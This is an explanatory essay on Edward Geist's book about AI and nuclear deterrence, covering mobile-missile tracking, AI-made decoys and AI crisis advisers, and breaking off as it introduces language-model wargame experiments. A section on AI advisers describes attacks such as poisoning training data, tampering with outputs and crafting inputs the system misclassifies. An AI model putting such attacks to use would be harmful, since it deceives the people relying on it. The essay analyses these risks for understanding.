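# Edward Geist's "Deterrence Under Uncertainty": AI, deception and decision aids in nuclear strategy

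## The book and the belief it disputes

Edward Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) is about how artificial intelligence might affect nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Since the 1990s, many American officers and analysts have expected sensors and computers to show commanders everything that matters on a battlefield in time to act on it. A state that could see this much might find another state's hidden nuclear weapons and destroy them in one attack. Geist argues, largely from computer science, that nobody should count on computers to provide such a complete view. According to the publisher's summary, AI could also matter a great deal to deterrence even if the hidden weapons stay safe.

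Geist is a senior policy researcher at RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US military. He received a doctorate in Russian history from the University of North Carolina in 2013, then held nuclear security fellowships at Stanford and RAND. His first book, *Armageddon Insurance* (2019), is a history of civil defence in the United States and the Soviet Union. His RAND publications since *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* have kept to that book's theme, and include a 2025 report on what even superintelligent computers could not do and another on modelling how nuclear crises escalate.

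Oxford University Press published the hardback on 31 August 2023 and the paperback on 28 August 2025. The book has an introduction, six chapters and a conclusion titled "A Case for (Tempered) Optimism". The first two chapters are "The Emerging Strategic Environment" and "From Celluloid Nightmares to Silicon Realities". The third, "No Place to Hide?", covers the search for concealed forces. The fourth, "Recipe for a WOPR", borrows the name of the nuclear war computer in the film *WarGames* (1983). Geist uses the name as shorthand for a machine that could plan and direct a nuclear war. The fifth, "Fog-of-War Machines", covers automated systems that plan deception, and the sixth is "Strategic Stability in a Deception-Dominant World". Three appendices contain the mathematics: one on tracking, one on concealment and deception in terms of Bayesian probability (the rules for revising a belief as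 evidence comes in), and one that sketches a model of what Geist calls ontological confrontation.

### Why nuclear powers hide their weapons

Deterrence depends on some of a country's nuclear weapons surviving an attack, because its threat to retaliate would be empty if a surprise strike could destroy them all. Strategists call attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons, rather than its cities, "counterforce". Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable to counterforce because the silos cannot move and modern warheads are accurate enough to hit them.

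A government with vulnerable silos can keep its missiles on high alert and fire them while an attack is still under way. Its leaders then have only minutes to decide and must rely entirely on the warning system. In 1983, the Soviet system malfunctioned and falsely reported an American attack. The alternative is to hide some weapons so well that they would survive any attack, which lets leaders wait until they are sure an attack is real. Weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate are called a second-strike force.

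Geography and tradition have shaped how each country hides its nuclear forces. According to Gottemoeller (2021), in *The Standstill Conundrum*, the United States has relied on submarines in the deep ocean, while Russia and China, as land powers, have relied mostly on mobile missile launchers, some of them hidden in the Russian taiga. Britain and France keep their strategic forces at sea. A force that can count on surviving an attack can also be small. Britain and France sized theirs to get through Moscow's missile defences and never tried to match Russia's arsenal.

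Moving helps a launcher survive even after a sensor has spotted it. Suppose an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is when it fires a weapon at it. If the weapon takes time *t* to arrive and the launcher drives away at speed *v* over open ground, the launcher could be anywhere inside a circle of radius *vt*. If each warhead destroys launchers within a radius *r*, the attacker needs at least (*vt*/*r*)² warheads to cover the circle, and never fewer than one. Doubling the flight time quadruples that number. Roads and terrain change the numbers in practice, but the same reasoning explains why the attacker wants fresh information and short distances.

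*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports some results from RAND's more detailed modelling of the problem. Against a single mobile launcher, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads from submarine-launched missiles with a ten-minute flight time, or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles could be enough if fired from close by. With flight times of a few minutes, even conventional munitions might work, and a threat to use those is far more believable than a threat of nuclear attack. So finding the launchers would not be enough to disarm a country. The attacker would also need weapons based very near them, which the defender would notice with alarm.

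Strategic stability is the condition in which rivals have no strong incentive to strike first, escalate a crisis or race for arms. Geist and Lohn divide it into three parts. First-strike stability holds when no state can launch a surprise attack without fear of devastating retaliation. Crisis stability holds when a confrontation already under way does not push leaders into escalation, even though they feel they cannot back down and both sides are moving nuclear forces as signals. Arms race stability holds when neither side has a military advantage worth exploiting. These aims can conflict. Large, automatic retaliation is the best guarantee against a surprise attack but very dangerous in a crisis, when a false alarm or misread signal could trigger it. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, use a narrower definition that covers only incentives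 for nuclear use during a conflict. On either definition, stability depends heavily on forces that an enemy cannot find.

### The promise of seeing everything

The belief that Geist disputes developed around conventional war. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, the Stanford security scholar Herbert Lin (2025) traces it to the 1991 Gulf War. American precision weapons and surveillance systems, built on investments that began in the 1970s, helped a coalition drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait within 100 hours of the start of the ground offensive, with remarkably few losses of its own. Many military decision-makers concluded that a revolution in battlefield awareness was close.

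In October 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, told a symposium in Los Angeles that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and "target anything that moves on the surface of the Earth". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the line became something of an unofficial Air Force slogan. Air Force Magazine (1997) described the idea as central to the service's new strategic plan, "Global Engagement".

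Admiral William Owens was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest post in the US military, during the first Clinton administration. Schrage (2001), in the review *War's Coming Digital Fog*, described Owens's book *Lifting the Fog of War* (2001) as an argument about what a high-tech military should look like. In the book, Owens predicted that American commanders would see "everything of military significance in the combat zone". He had been working on the idea for years, and had written the introduction to Johnson and Libicki's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (1995), whose title became one of the movement's catchphrases.

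According to Insight Turkey's review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, the book's main target is this ideal, which Geist calls "splendid situational awareness" and traces back to SAGE, the computerised American air defence network of the 1950s. Geist and Lohn recount that in the late 1980s a US research project, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, tried to use the AI of the day to turn reconnaissance data into plans for crewed B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile launchers with nuclear weapons.

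Neither Fogleman nor Owens was mainly talking about nuclear forces, but a sensor network that can find anything that moves can also find a missile launcher. In the past decade several analysts have extended the argument to nuclear forces, most of them as a warning.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of the New START arms treaty with Russia, wrote in 2021 that she expected the nuclear powers to lose the survivability of their second-strike forces in 20 or 25 years, all at roughly the same time. She bases her argument that mobile missiles will become vulnerable on existing equipment. Commercial satellite constellations already pass over the same spot several times a day and can image it through darkness and cloud, using infrared and other methods. AI can sort the pictures quickly enough to be useful to an attacker, though not yet in real time. She is more tentative about submarines.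 She had long doubted that anyone could make the oceans transparent, but progress in quantum sensing, a family of very sensitive new detectors, led her to wonder whether it might be possible.

The result would be what Gottemoeller calls the "standstill conundrum". Every additional missile would be open to attack as soon as a country deployed it, and even submarines would face the use-them-or-lose-them pressure that now applies to silos. She allowed that shared vulnerability might be stabilising if all the powers were equally exposed. The dangerous period would be the transition, when one country was ahead of the others.

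Paul Bracken, who had contributed a chapter to the 1995 volume that Owens introduced, made a different case for this view in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). He argued that the breakthrough might come from many ordinary sources used together, such as drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and reports from insiders, rather than from a single super-satellite or other sensor. In the Cold War a satellite passed over now and then, but in the future many kinds of sensor would "touch" the same target repeatedly without its owner noticing. AI would direct the sensors, find the target in the data and pass it to fast, precise weapons. Combined with massive cyber attack, this would create a plausible first-strike threat of a kind unseen since the 1980s, when a similar mix of new technologies frightened Moscow into dangerous nuclear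 practices. Smaller nuclear powers such as Pakistan and North Korea would be the most exposed. They might also make a crisis worse by sending all their launchers out of their bases at once, which no country has ever done.

Lin quotes Geist as saying that Bracken suggests the "long-prophesied epoch of splendid situational awareness is finally at hand". In his own report, however, Bracken predicts that states under observation will build more missiles, deploy decoys and use AI to fabricate false pictures of where their forces are. He treats efforts to fool the trackers as a standing feature of the new arms race. On that point he and Geist are closer than the paraphrase suggests, but they disagree about whether the hiders or the trackers are likely to gain the advantage.

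James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, gives the broadest version in the Modern War Institute's *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Johnson wrote in 2021 that AI could make the hunt for mobile nuclear forces "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before", and that an attacker might not need nuclear weapons to destroy them. Swarms of small drones, for instance, could search for launchers and submarines and then attack them. He also argued that deterrence suffers if a state merely believes its second-strike force is exposed, whether or not any of this works. In tentative support, Horowitz (2026) suggests that the less confidence nuclear states have in their second-strike forces, the more likely they are to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed.

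All of these are forecasts. Johnson calls the whole discussion largely theoretical and speculative, and Gottemoeller's timetable is a judgement about trends, with no calculation behind it. The quarter-century that Fogleman named ended in 2025, and specialists still describe these capabilities as possibilities. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, say that a combination of new technologies "could" enable persistent tracking of submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) say that sensors, AI and precision weapons "may" put such forces at risk. But a second-strike force has to work even in the worst case, so the possibility alone would worry a planner in Moscow or Beijing.

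### Three workshops and three camps

Before he wrote about AI, Geist argued in *Deterrence Stability in the Cyber Age* (2015) that bad information would probably prevent analysts from building models of cyber war like those they had used to judge the nuclear balance in the Cold War. Three workshops that RAND held in 2017 on how AI might affect nuclear security by 2040 were a more direct precursor to *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Geist wrote up the results with Andrew Lohn, a RAND engineer.

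The first workshop met in Santa Monica on 1 May, with 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers in nuclear or AI-related fields. They worked through imagined futures, such as China having nuclear parity or Pakistan having successfully used tactical nuclear weapons against India. For these futures, they looked for uses of AI that the states involved might want. The second workshop, in San Francisco on 25 May, had 19 participants: seven from AI, five from national security, three from both and four from neither. The third met in Arlington, Virginia, on 9 June. Its 15 participants were mostly policy people, including officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department.

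The later book's question came up in roughly its final form in San Francisco, where the organisers asked subgroups whether AI could let a state track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. A group made up mainly of nuclear experts concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these systems, one neural network learns to produce fakes that get past a second network that judges them. The group argued that most machine learning is inherently open to such manipulation, so states could use the same techniques to keep their launchers hidden. Two weeks later, the policy specialists in Arlington took up the problem. They preferred to attack the enemy's sensors and communications, and reached no consensus about the fakes, possibly because few of them knew the technique.

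Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions they had heard into three camps. *Complacents* thought the task too hard because there would be too little data and even advanced AI would be unable to tell real launchers from decoys. *Alarmists* thought AI could upset the nuclear balance, and some opposed any use of algorithms in nuclear decisions. They added that a tracking system could do harm merely by looking effective, since a country that fears for its second-strike force may build more weapons or strike first. *Subversionists* pointed out that an adversary can easily fool a machine learning system. In their view, a state can worry less about its launchers if it trusts its ability to mislead the enemy's trackers, but may be tempted to attack if it thinks it can blind the enemy's warning system.

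Geist and Lohn identified the camps themselves from the discussion, without a vote, and the sample was small and unusual. They suspected that it underrepresented the Complacents, because the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues. They drew on both camps in their conclusion. They thought the technical obstacles to tracking every launcher were severe, and feared that AI might do damage by working just well enough to make everyone unsure. Participants also discussed machines that would advise leaders in a crisis, which raise the same problem of deception.

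By October 2019 Geist had moved firmly toward the Subversionists. In *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019), he and his RAND colleague Marjory Blumenthal quoted the promises of the 1990s and of Owens and observed that two decades of progress in information technology had failed to fulfil them. Conventional wisdom, they wrote, had always assumed that better information technology would help the "finders", who search for forces, at the expense of the "hiders", who conceal them. They put that assumption down to wishful thinking more than technical assessment. According to a note under the essay, a Smith Richardson Strategy and Policy Fellowship funded the book. RAND's notice of the essay confirms that Geist received the fellowship to write about artificial intelligence and nuclear warfare.

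## Why Geist thinks AI favours those who hide

Geist and Blumenthal's 2019 essay already made the core argument. Anyone searching for hidden weapons has to work from reports that may be false, and combining many of them into one picture is a hard computing problem. The side hiding the weapons knows exactly what they look like, so it can use AI to produce convincing fakes. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and some are stronger than others.

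### Data of doubtful quality

Information about an enemy can be wrong in many ways. According to Lin, Geist's examples include false reports of troop movements from enemy agents, missile-test data from faulty sensors and forecasts by drunk meteorologists. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to discount, and by how much, but cannot get it from the reports alone. More data might help to test the theory, but the quality of that data would be uncertain too.

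Bayes' rule shows where the theory comes in. Suppose a sensor flags an object as a missile launcher. Let *p* be the share of launchers among all the objects the sensor examines, *h* the chance that it flags a launcher, and *f* the chance that it flags something else by mistake. The probability that the flagged object really is a launcher is then

*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A faster computer does not help anyone who has the wrong values for *h* and *f*. The searching side can measure both on a test range with its own trucks and dummies, but it needs the values for the enemy's launchers and dummies on the day of the attack. If the enemy has changed either, the calculation will give a wrong answer even if it is done correctly. Geist and Blumenthal say that "wrong assumptions will lead to wrong conclusions" even with a superintelligent AI doing the work.

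This claim allows that more data can sometimes help. An insider's report or a captured vehicle could correct the estimates, and Bracken included insiders and hacked computers among his sources for this kind of hunt. But the searchers would still have to decide whether the insider was honest.

### The cost of combining reports

Geist's other reason for doubt comes from computational complexity, the study of how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Lin explains that any set of sensor data fits many possible battlefields. Extra sensors rule some of them out, but the need to check each new report against all the others can make demand for computing grow faster than supply. Geist compares the task to getting a permit from a Kafkaesque bureaucracy, where an official cannot sign one form until the applicant has filled in another, and the permit may take centuries even if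 every clerk works overtime.

Tracking is a good example. Suppose a satellite passes over ten known launchers and returns ten unlabelled reports of their new positions. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair launchers with reports. With 20 launchers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about 77 years to try them all.

But the huge number of possible pairings does not make the problem hard, because standard algorithms find the best one without trying them all. The number of steps grows roughly as the cube of the number of launchers, so 20 launchers take thousands of steps, which a phone could do instantly. *Machine Learning Methods for Data Association in Multi-Object Tracking* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that many efficient algorithms exist for matching two sets in this way.

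The problem becomes harder when the analyst has to join sightings from three satellite passes into tracks. The link between a first and a second sighting may look reasonable, and so may the link between the second and a third, while the three together imply a turn that no truck could make. The analyst therefore has to judge each set of three sightings as a whole, and cannot settle the matches between the first two passes before considering the third. In general this problem is NP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm solves all large cases in a practical amount of time.

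Engineers run into this regularly. *Cooperative Multi-Satellite ISAC Networks* (2026) deals with satellites that use the same signals for communication and sensing. Each gateway produces an unlabelled list of possible target positions, so the network has to work out which positions belong to the same target. Matching the lists is NP-hard when there are three or more gateways, as there usually are in practice. The paper's method starts from one gateway's list and efficiently builds a good match, but doesn't guarantee the best one.

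Moratuwage, Vo and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Scan Multi-Sensor Multi-Object State Estimation*, note that a tracker would ideally use every measurement from every sensor over the whole period, but that the computation is infeasible. They rely instead on Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws parts of a solution at random while favouring the more likely choices. The method worked in their experiments, which used simulated data.

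Geist and Blumenthal wrote in 2019 that existing systems for information fusion, which combine reports from many sensors into one estimate, worked fairly well when there was little noise or clutter, but their performance fell quickly in harder conditions. Some analysts thought the usual methods were unsound, so that even a perfect implementation with good data might put a target in the wrong place. An enemy can also exploit the shortcuts that fusion algorithms take. For example, if an algorithm saves time by ignoring unlikely tracks, a launcher's crew can try to follow an unlikely route.

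### What the hider knows

Strategists have long disagreed about the value of deception. Sun Tzu thought all warfare was based on it, while Clausewitz considered it a last resort. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that deception has not dominated war because armies have practised it unsystematically. British planners in the Second World War had no systematic method, though they persuaded the Germans to expect the Allied invasion at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. Deception also takes troops and equipment that a commander could use to attack the enemy directly, and it can backfire if the enemy sees through it.

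Geist and Blumenthal thought machine learning could make deception systematic. Their main example was the generative adversarial network, the technique raised at the San Francisco workshop, in which one network makes fakes and another judges them, and the first improves as the second does. In 2019 these networks were best known for producing photorealistic faces of people who did not exist. Geist and Blumenthal proposed using them to fake a military target's sensor signature, the pattern of radar reflections, heat or radio signals by which a sensor recognises it.

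A country that trains such a system on its own launchers can record as many real examples as it likes, while the enemy may have only a few. Tools that detect deepfakes look for small statistical differences between fakes and real examples, so they need a trustworthy collection of real ones. The country hiding its launchers can spoil that collection by adding fake-looking artefacts to its genuine signals. If real launchers and decoys then produce a given signal equally often, no detector, however powerful, can use that signal to tell them apart.

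The hiders also have only part of the information they need. They know their own launchers but not the enemy's sensors and software, so they have to train their fakes against a guess about those systems. A decoy that fools one kind of radar may be obviously fake on another. Geist and Blumenthal quote Bracken's remark that it is hard to prove that a deception will work.

Some deceptions make the enemy believe a particular falsehood, as with the Pas-de-Calais, while others only leave the enemy unsure what to believe. Geist and Blumenthal call the second kind "ambiguity-increasing" and illustrate it with an AI-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. They imagine an army doing the same on a battlefield with decoys, fake radio traffic and carefully arranged real equipment. The sensors would work normally, but neither people nor machines could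 make sense of the data. Ambiguity may be enough to protect a second-strike force, because an attacker who wants to disarm a country has to be right about nearly every launcher.

The numbers in this example are invented and are not Geist's. A country has 100 mobile launchers and 900 decoys. The enemy's sensor flags 90% of the launchers and 5% of the decoys as launchers, which makes 90 + 45 = 135 flags, two-thirds of them correct. The country then builds better decoys, and the sensor flags 60% of them. That makes 90 + 540 = 630 flags, of which only one in seven is correct. The sensor misses ten launchers in both cases.

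Geist and Lohn estimate that an attacker would need three large submarine-launched warheads for each launcher. At that rate, striking every flagged object would take 405 warheads if the defender used the poor decoys and 1,890 if it used the good ones. Better decoys increase the number of warheads needed, but an attacker with enough warheads could still fire at all 630 flagged objects and destroy the same 90 launchers. The ten launchers that the sensor missed could retaliate in either case.

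The attacker could respond by using more sensors. Suppose it has three, each as good as the first one was against the poor decoys, and counts an object as a launcher if at least two of them flag it. If their errors are independent, the attacker correctly identifies about 97 of the 100 launchers and mistakes only about seven of the 900 decoys for launchers. Bracken expected this kind of improvement from combining many ordinary sources. But if a decoy has the right shape, heat and radio signals, the sensors will tend to be wrong about the same objects, and three of them may be little better than one. Much of the disagreement between Bracken and Geist is therefore about whether the hiders can make different sensors fail together.

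### Fog-of-war machines

Geist and Blumenthal introduced the name "fog of war machines" for automated planners that use deception to make the enemy's information worse. Insight Turkey's review of Geist's book lists components from its fifth chapter: AI-generated images, fake signals, physical objects designed to trick image classifiers, and false data fed to the enemy in real time. According to the review, Geist calls the strategy "Anti-WOPR". If a state can stop its enemy from having a machine that understands the whole battlefield, it does not need one itself.

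Lin thinks the most important point is that countries will respond to a threat to their weapons, and he calls it absurd to imagine that they would let their second-strike forces become vulnerable without doing everything they could to prevent it. They can simulate an attack on their own forces and try out countermeasures, whereas the attacker has to plan without knowing which countermeasures it will meet. When missile defences threatened ballistic missiles, countries added multiple warheads and devices to help the missiles get through. When radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it, dropped chaff (strips of metal that clutter a radar screen) and flew low. These precedents show that hiders adapt, but not that they always adapt in time, so Gottemoeller's dangerous transition could still happen before they do.

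### Lin's two qualifications

Lin accepts the complexity argument but does not think it makes battlefield awareness hopeless. He points out that the intractability result applies to the worst case. Many real situations may be far easier, and a designer who understands the problem well might be able to show that the worst case will never come up.

In war, however, the enemy helps to choose the case, so a designer cannot assume that hard cases will be rare. But the hiders cannot create just any hard case, because they have to build it from real trucks, decoys and roads, usually without knowing which algorithm they are trying to defeat. Complexity theory therefore gives a good general reason not to assume in advance that a tracking system will work, but it does not prove that the system would fail. In Geist's words, as quoted by Lin, lifting the fog of war is something computers "cannot be counted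 upon to do".

Lin also notes that an approximate answer may be good enough and can take far less computing. Some approximation algorithms guarantee a limit on the error. An approximation ratio of 2, for instance, means that the total error of a match is at most twice that of the best possible match. The guarantee holds only if the designer's assumptions about the problem are right.

Such a guarantee is more useful to an air traffic controller than to someone planning a disarming strike, because it covers only how well a match fits the reports, and the attacker needs to know where each launcher is. Two matches may fit almost equally well yet put the same launcher in different valleys. Even the best possible match is only the best explanation of the reports, and if the reports come from decoys, that explanation may be the one the hiders wanted the attacker to reach.

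Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, made a similar concession about AI in general in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He wrote that much of complexity theory concerns worst cases, and that AI often gets around them with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he thought heuristics also had limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence could not find even good approximate solutions to some kinds of problem. Tracking is NP-hard, but that does not show it is one of these problems.

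Together, these points considerably weaken the complexity argument when it stands alone. The launcher and decoy example needed almost no computing. The attacker was stuck because the sensor could not tell good decoys from launchers, and solving every matching problem instantly would not have changed that. Doubtful data and active deception are stronger grounds for Geist's conclusion. Complexity adds to them mainly by forcing searchers to take shortcuts that a deceiver can exploit.

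### AI progress since 2023

NP-hardness is a mathematical property of a problem, so the great improvement in AI since the book came out does not remove it. Better models may well find better shortcuts, or notice differences between launchers and decoys that human analysts missed, but they can also help design decoys without those differences.

Geist has since considered much more capable machines. His 2025 RAND paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, presents a preliminary framework for identifying fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence. He also wrote a January 2026 RAND report with Burdette and five others, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. One of the four competitions is hiding versus finding. The report recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of "mass, deception,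 mission command, and cyber resilience".

According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the RAND team argues that the fog of war will remain, and might thicken, even if AI can combine satellite images, intercepted signals and radar faster than any human analyst. The article describes fog-of-war machines more practically than the 2019 essay did. They would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops while no satellite was overhead, and generate fake radio traffic. They would also deliberately reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. A clever hider with cheap decoys could then keep a much richer opponent uncertain.

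ScienceBlog gives two reasons for this. The first is that information fusion is NP-hard, so no amount of processing power guarantees an answer in time. Lin's qualifications apply here too, since an attacker might not need a guarantee. The second is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. This seems right, but a very capable AI might get the missing information by directing sensors to better places or breaking into the enemy's networks. Geist helped write the report, so it is better treated as evidence of what he and his colleagues now think than as independent support for his book.

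Others hold similar views about deception. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) uses the term "fog of war machine" for generative AI that makes false radar, acoustic and thermal signatures meant to fool machines more than people. In Tucker (2026), *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, American officials say the information environment is already much less transparent than it used to be and that AI will make it worse.

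China's armed forces have begun to train to deceive AI. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, describe a programme of "counter-AI warfare". Troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to put false data into an opponent's systems and to swamp its computers with noise.

But China is also working on the searchers' side of the problem. Singer and Graham report in Defense One (2025) that a drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023, so its pilots had to tell them apart. A Chinese study from 2024 set out a framework for underwater drones that would recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. To do that reliably, the drones would need an accurate model of what the decoys sound like, and the ship's navy would have good reason to change the sound.

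## AI advice in a nuclear crisis

In a nuclear war, AI could launch weapons, find targets for them, or advise the people who decide whether to use them. Governments have been more interested in targeting and advice than in the automated launch imagined in films such as *WarGames*. Advice also raises Geist's problem of deception, because an enemy can try to fool an AI adviser just as it can try to fool a sensor.

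### Launching, targeting and advising

The Soviet Union came closest to automatic launch. Late in the Cold War, its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. According to Geist and Lohn, Soviet leaders reportedly considered a system nicknamed "Dead Hand", which would have automatically fired the surviving missiles if it could not reach the political leadership. They seem to have chosen a version called Perimetr instead, which would automatically pass launch authority to field commanders but still required a human to act. Russian media say that Perimetr still exists and uses some kind of AI.

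Geist and Lohn treat this as the one notable exception. Officials in both superpowers were determined to keep the launch decision in their own hands, and automatic retaliation would not have solved most of their problems. It might deter a surprise attack, but it does not help a country force concessions from an enemy or control a confrontation over Berlin or Cuba.

The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, an American project aimed at Soviet mobile launchers, used expert systems for targeting. Expert systems are programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. The software controlled no weapons, but Geist and Lohn think the full set of systems planned around the project would have severely threatened the Soviet arsenal. Human control over launch therefore does not stop AI from upsetting the nuclear balance.

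In an NPR interview about the book, carried by the Missouri radio station KBIA, Geist told Scott Simon that the military was "not so eager to replace human decision-makers with machines", although it was very interested in other uses of AI. A real version of WOPR, the computer in the film *WarGames*, would also have to reason well from doubtful information, and Geist repeated that a bigger computer cannot supply knowledge its owner lacks. An AI adviser has the same limitation, but its users can overrule it if they notice that something is wrong.

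### The case for and against an AI adviser

Geist and Lohn thought in 2018 that AI might well be able to advise on some aspects of escalation by 2040. DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten the world champion at Go, and they expected later systems to play parts of military wargames better than people could. Commanders would then probably rate a machine's suggestions at least as highly as a human adviser's, whether or not success in games justified that trust. Some participants in RAND's workshops could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others easily could. The split seemed to be generational.

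People make mistakes under pressure, and an AI adviser that made fewer could prevent an unwanted war. More reliable analysis of warning data might prevent a repeat of the Soviet false alarm of 1983. Geist and Lohn also describe a bolder possibility, which they call "radical transparency", in which a state gives its adversary a copy of the algorithm that advises it on escalation. The adversary could then see what would provoke a nuclear response, which might make miscalculation nearly impossible. But the adversary could also escalate to just below that threshold, or search the copy for ways to fool the original. They answer that a state should assume the enemy will get the algorithm anyway, as cryptographers have assumed about their own systems since the nineteenth century, and should not field one that depends on secrecy.

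That standard is hard to meet because there are many ways to subvert such a system. A hacker could change the data going in, or alter the result between the computer and the display. An enemy could corrupt the training data without breaking in, by deliberately behaving in ways that teach the system a false precedent. Nobody has real data on nuclear exchanges to correct it, so developers would have to rely on simulations, wargames and exercises, though human advisers lack that data too.

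An enemy could also manipulate the inputs of a finished system. By 2018 researchers had shown that they could make an image classifier give whatever answer they liked by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. In a nuclear crisis, an enemy might do something similar by moving forces in a particular pattern or releasing certain statements in a certain order. It might not need access to the system to work out how. In Geist and Lohn's most alarming example, an enemy thinks it has found a pattern of launches and trajectories that the AI will classify as safe while the missiles are on their way. That belief could lead the enemy to start a war even if it is wrong.

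Unlike a flawed tracking system, which does harm mainly because the other side overrates it, a flawed AI adviser is dangerous because its own users overrate it. Workshop participants thought the risk would be greatest just after AI acquired a new capability, before anyone understood its limits. They expected AI to become less error-prone than people over time, and so to make war less likely. But a government that thinks it can predict escalation, even with good reason, may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

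### Why the better reasoner can lose

An AI adviser might make a crisis worse even if it resisted every attempt at deception. In the NPR interview, Geist said that the more rational side does not necessarily win a contest of threats, a point he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. In one of Schelling's examples, a negotiator makes a threat, then throws away his hearing aid in front of the other side. He can no longer hear any reply, so the other side has to give in or suffer the consequences.

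Some simple algebra shows why this works. Suppose a state faces a threat. If it stands firm, it gains *G* if the threat is a bluff and loses *L* if the threat is real. If it gives way, it gains nothing. It does better to stand firm only while the probability that the threat is real is below

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the loss is 99 times the gain, the threat works once the probability that it will be carried out reaches 1%. A sensible government may struggle to convince its opponent of even that, because carrying out a nuclear threat would probably destroy it too. A government that seems reckless, or has visibly given up control, will find it easier. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control.

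Geist worries mainly that machines may be better equipped than people to bargain ruthlessly, and less that they will be cleverer. A ruthless adviser might well get its government what it wants in several crises. But the method fails when both sides use it, because each has then made it hard to back away from a war that neither wants.

### False alarms and missed attacks

A leader who receives warning of an attack can err by retaliating against an attack that is not happening or by dismissing a real one. As with decoys, the probability that a warning is real depends partly on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day in peacetime is one in a million, a warning is about 1% likely to be real. If that chance rises to one in a hundred during a severe crisis,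 the same warning is about 99% likely to be real.

An adviser therefore has to judge the political situation as well as the sensor data. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape simulating an attack into a working American warning computer. The article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI combining all the sensor reports would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real. A realistic training tape contains the same reports that the sensors would produce in a real attack, so an adviser can recognise it only by using other evidence.

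Geist also worries about the opposite mistake, in which a president takes a real attack for a false alarm and does not retaliate until it is too late. If there is no retaliation at all, the attacker may be left with enough of the world to dominate it. Geist caused some alarm by writing that "some nuclear wars are potentially winnable", but explained to Simon that this is true only if the other side lets you win. A state could cause such a mistake by making its attack look like a malfunction, or by setting off so many false alarms beforehand that nobody believes the real attack.

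This makes a cautious AI adviser hard to design. An adviser that requires more evidence before it reports an attack will cause fewer accidental wars, but it also makes it easier for an enemy to disguise a real attack. The choice is much easier for leaders whose second-strike force lets them wait for proof, unless they fear that an attack will kill them before proof arrives.

Simon asked whether a skilled third party could convince the United States and Russia that each was attacking the other. Geist thought this was still pretty difficult, partly because of how governments confirm that a nuclear attack is under way. He did not elaborate, but he may have meant that they compare different kinds of sensors, such as satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that detect the warheads. If so, the third party would have to fool both at once. The training tape had a similar effect by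 accident, but it was already inside the computer, and an outsider would first have to break in.

Instead of faking the attack, a third party could worsen a crisis with forged statements or videos and wait for an ordinary malfunction to produce a false warning, which leaders would by then be far more ready to believe. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers.

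### Testing language models in simulated crises

Geist has since worked on a computer model of escalation. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)* (Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype meant to help the US government analyse nuclear strategy and the stability of crises. In computing, an ontology is an explicit description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate. ROMANCER assesses the risk that a crisis will escalate, so it is closer to a planner's aid than to a machine that tells a president what to do. A companion volume is a user guide to version 1.0.

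Kenneth Payne of King's College London instead had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with more warheads and the other with a much bigger army. The two powers were loosely based on the early Cold War rivals. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

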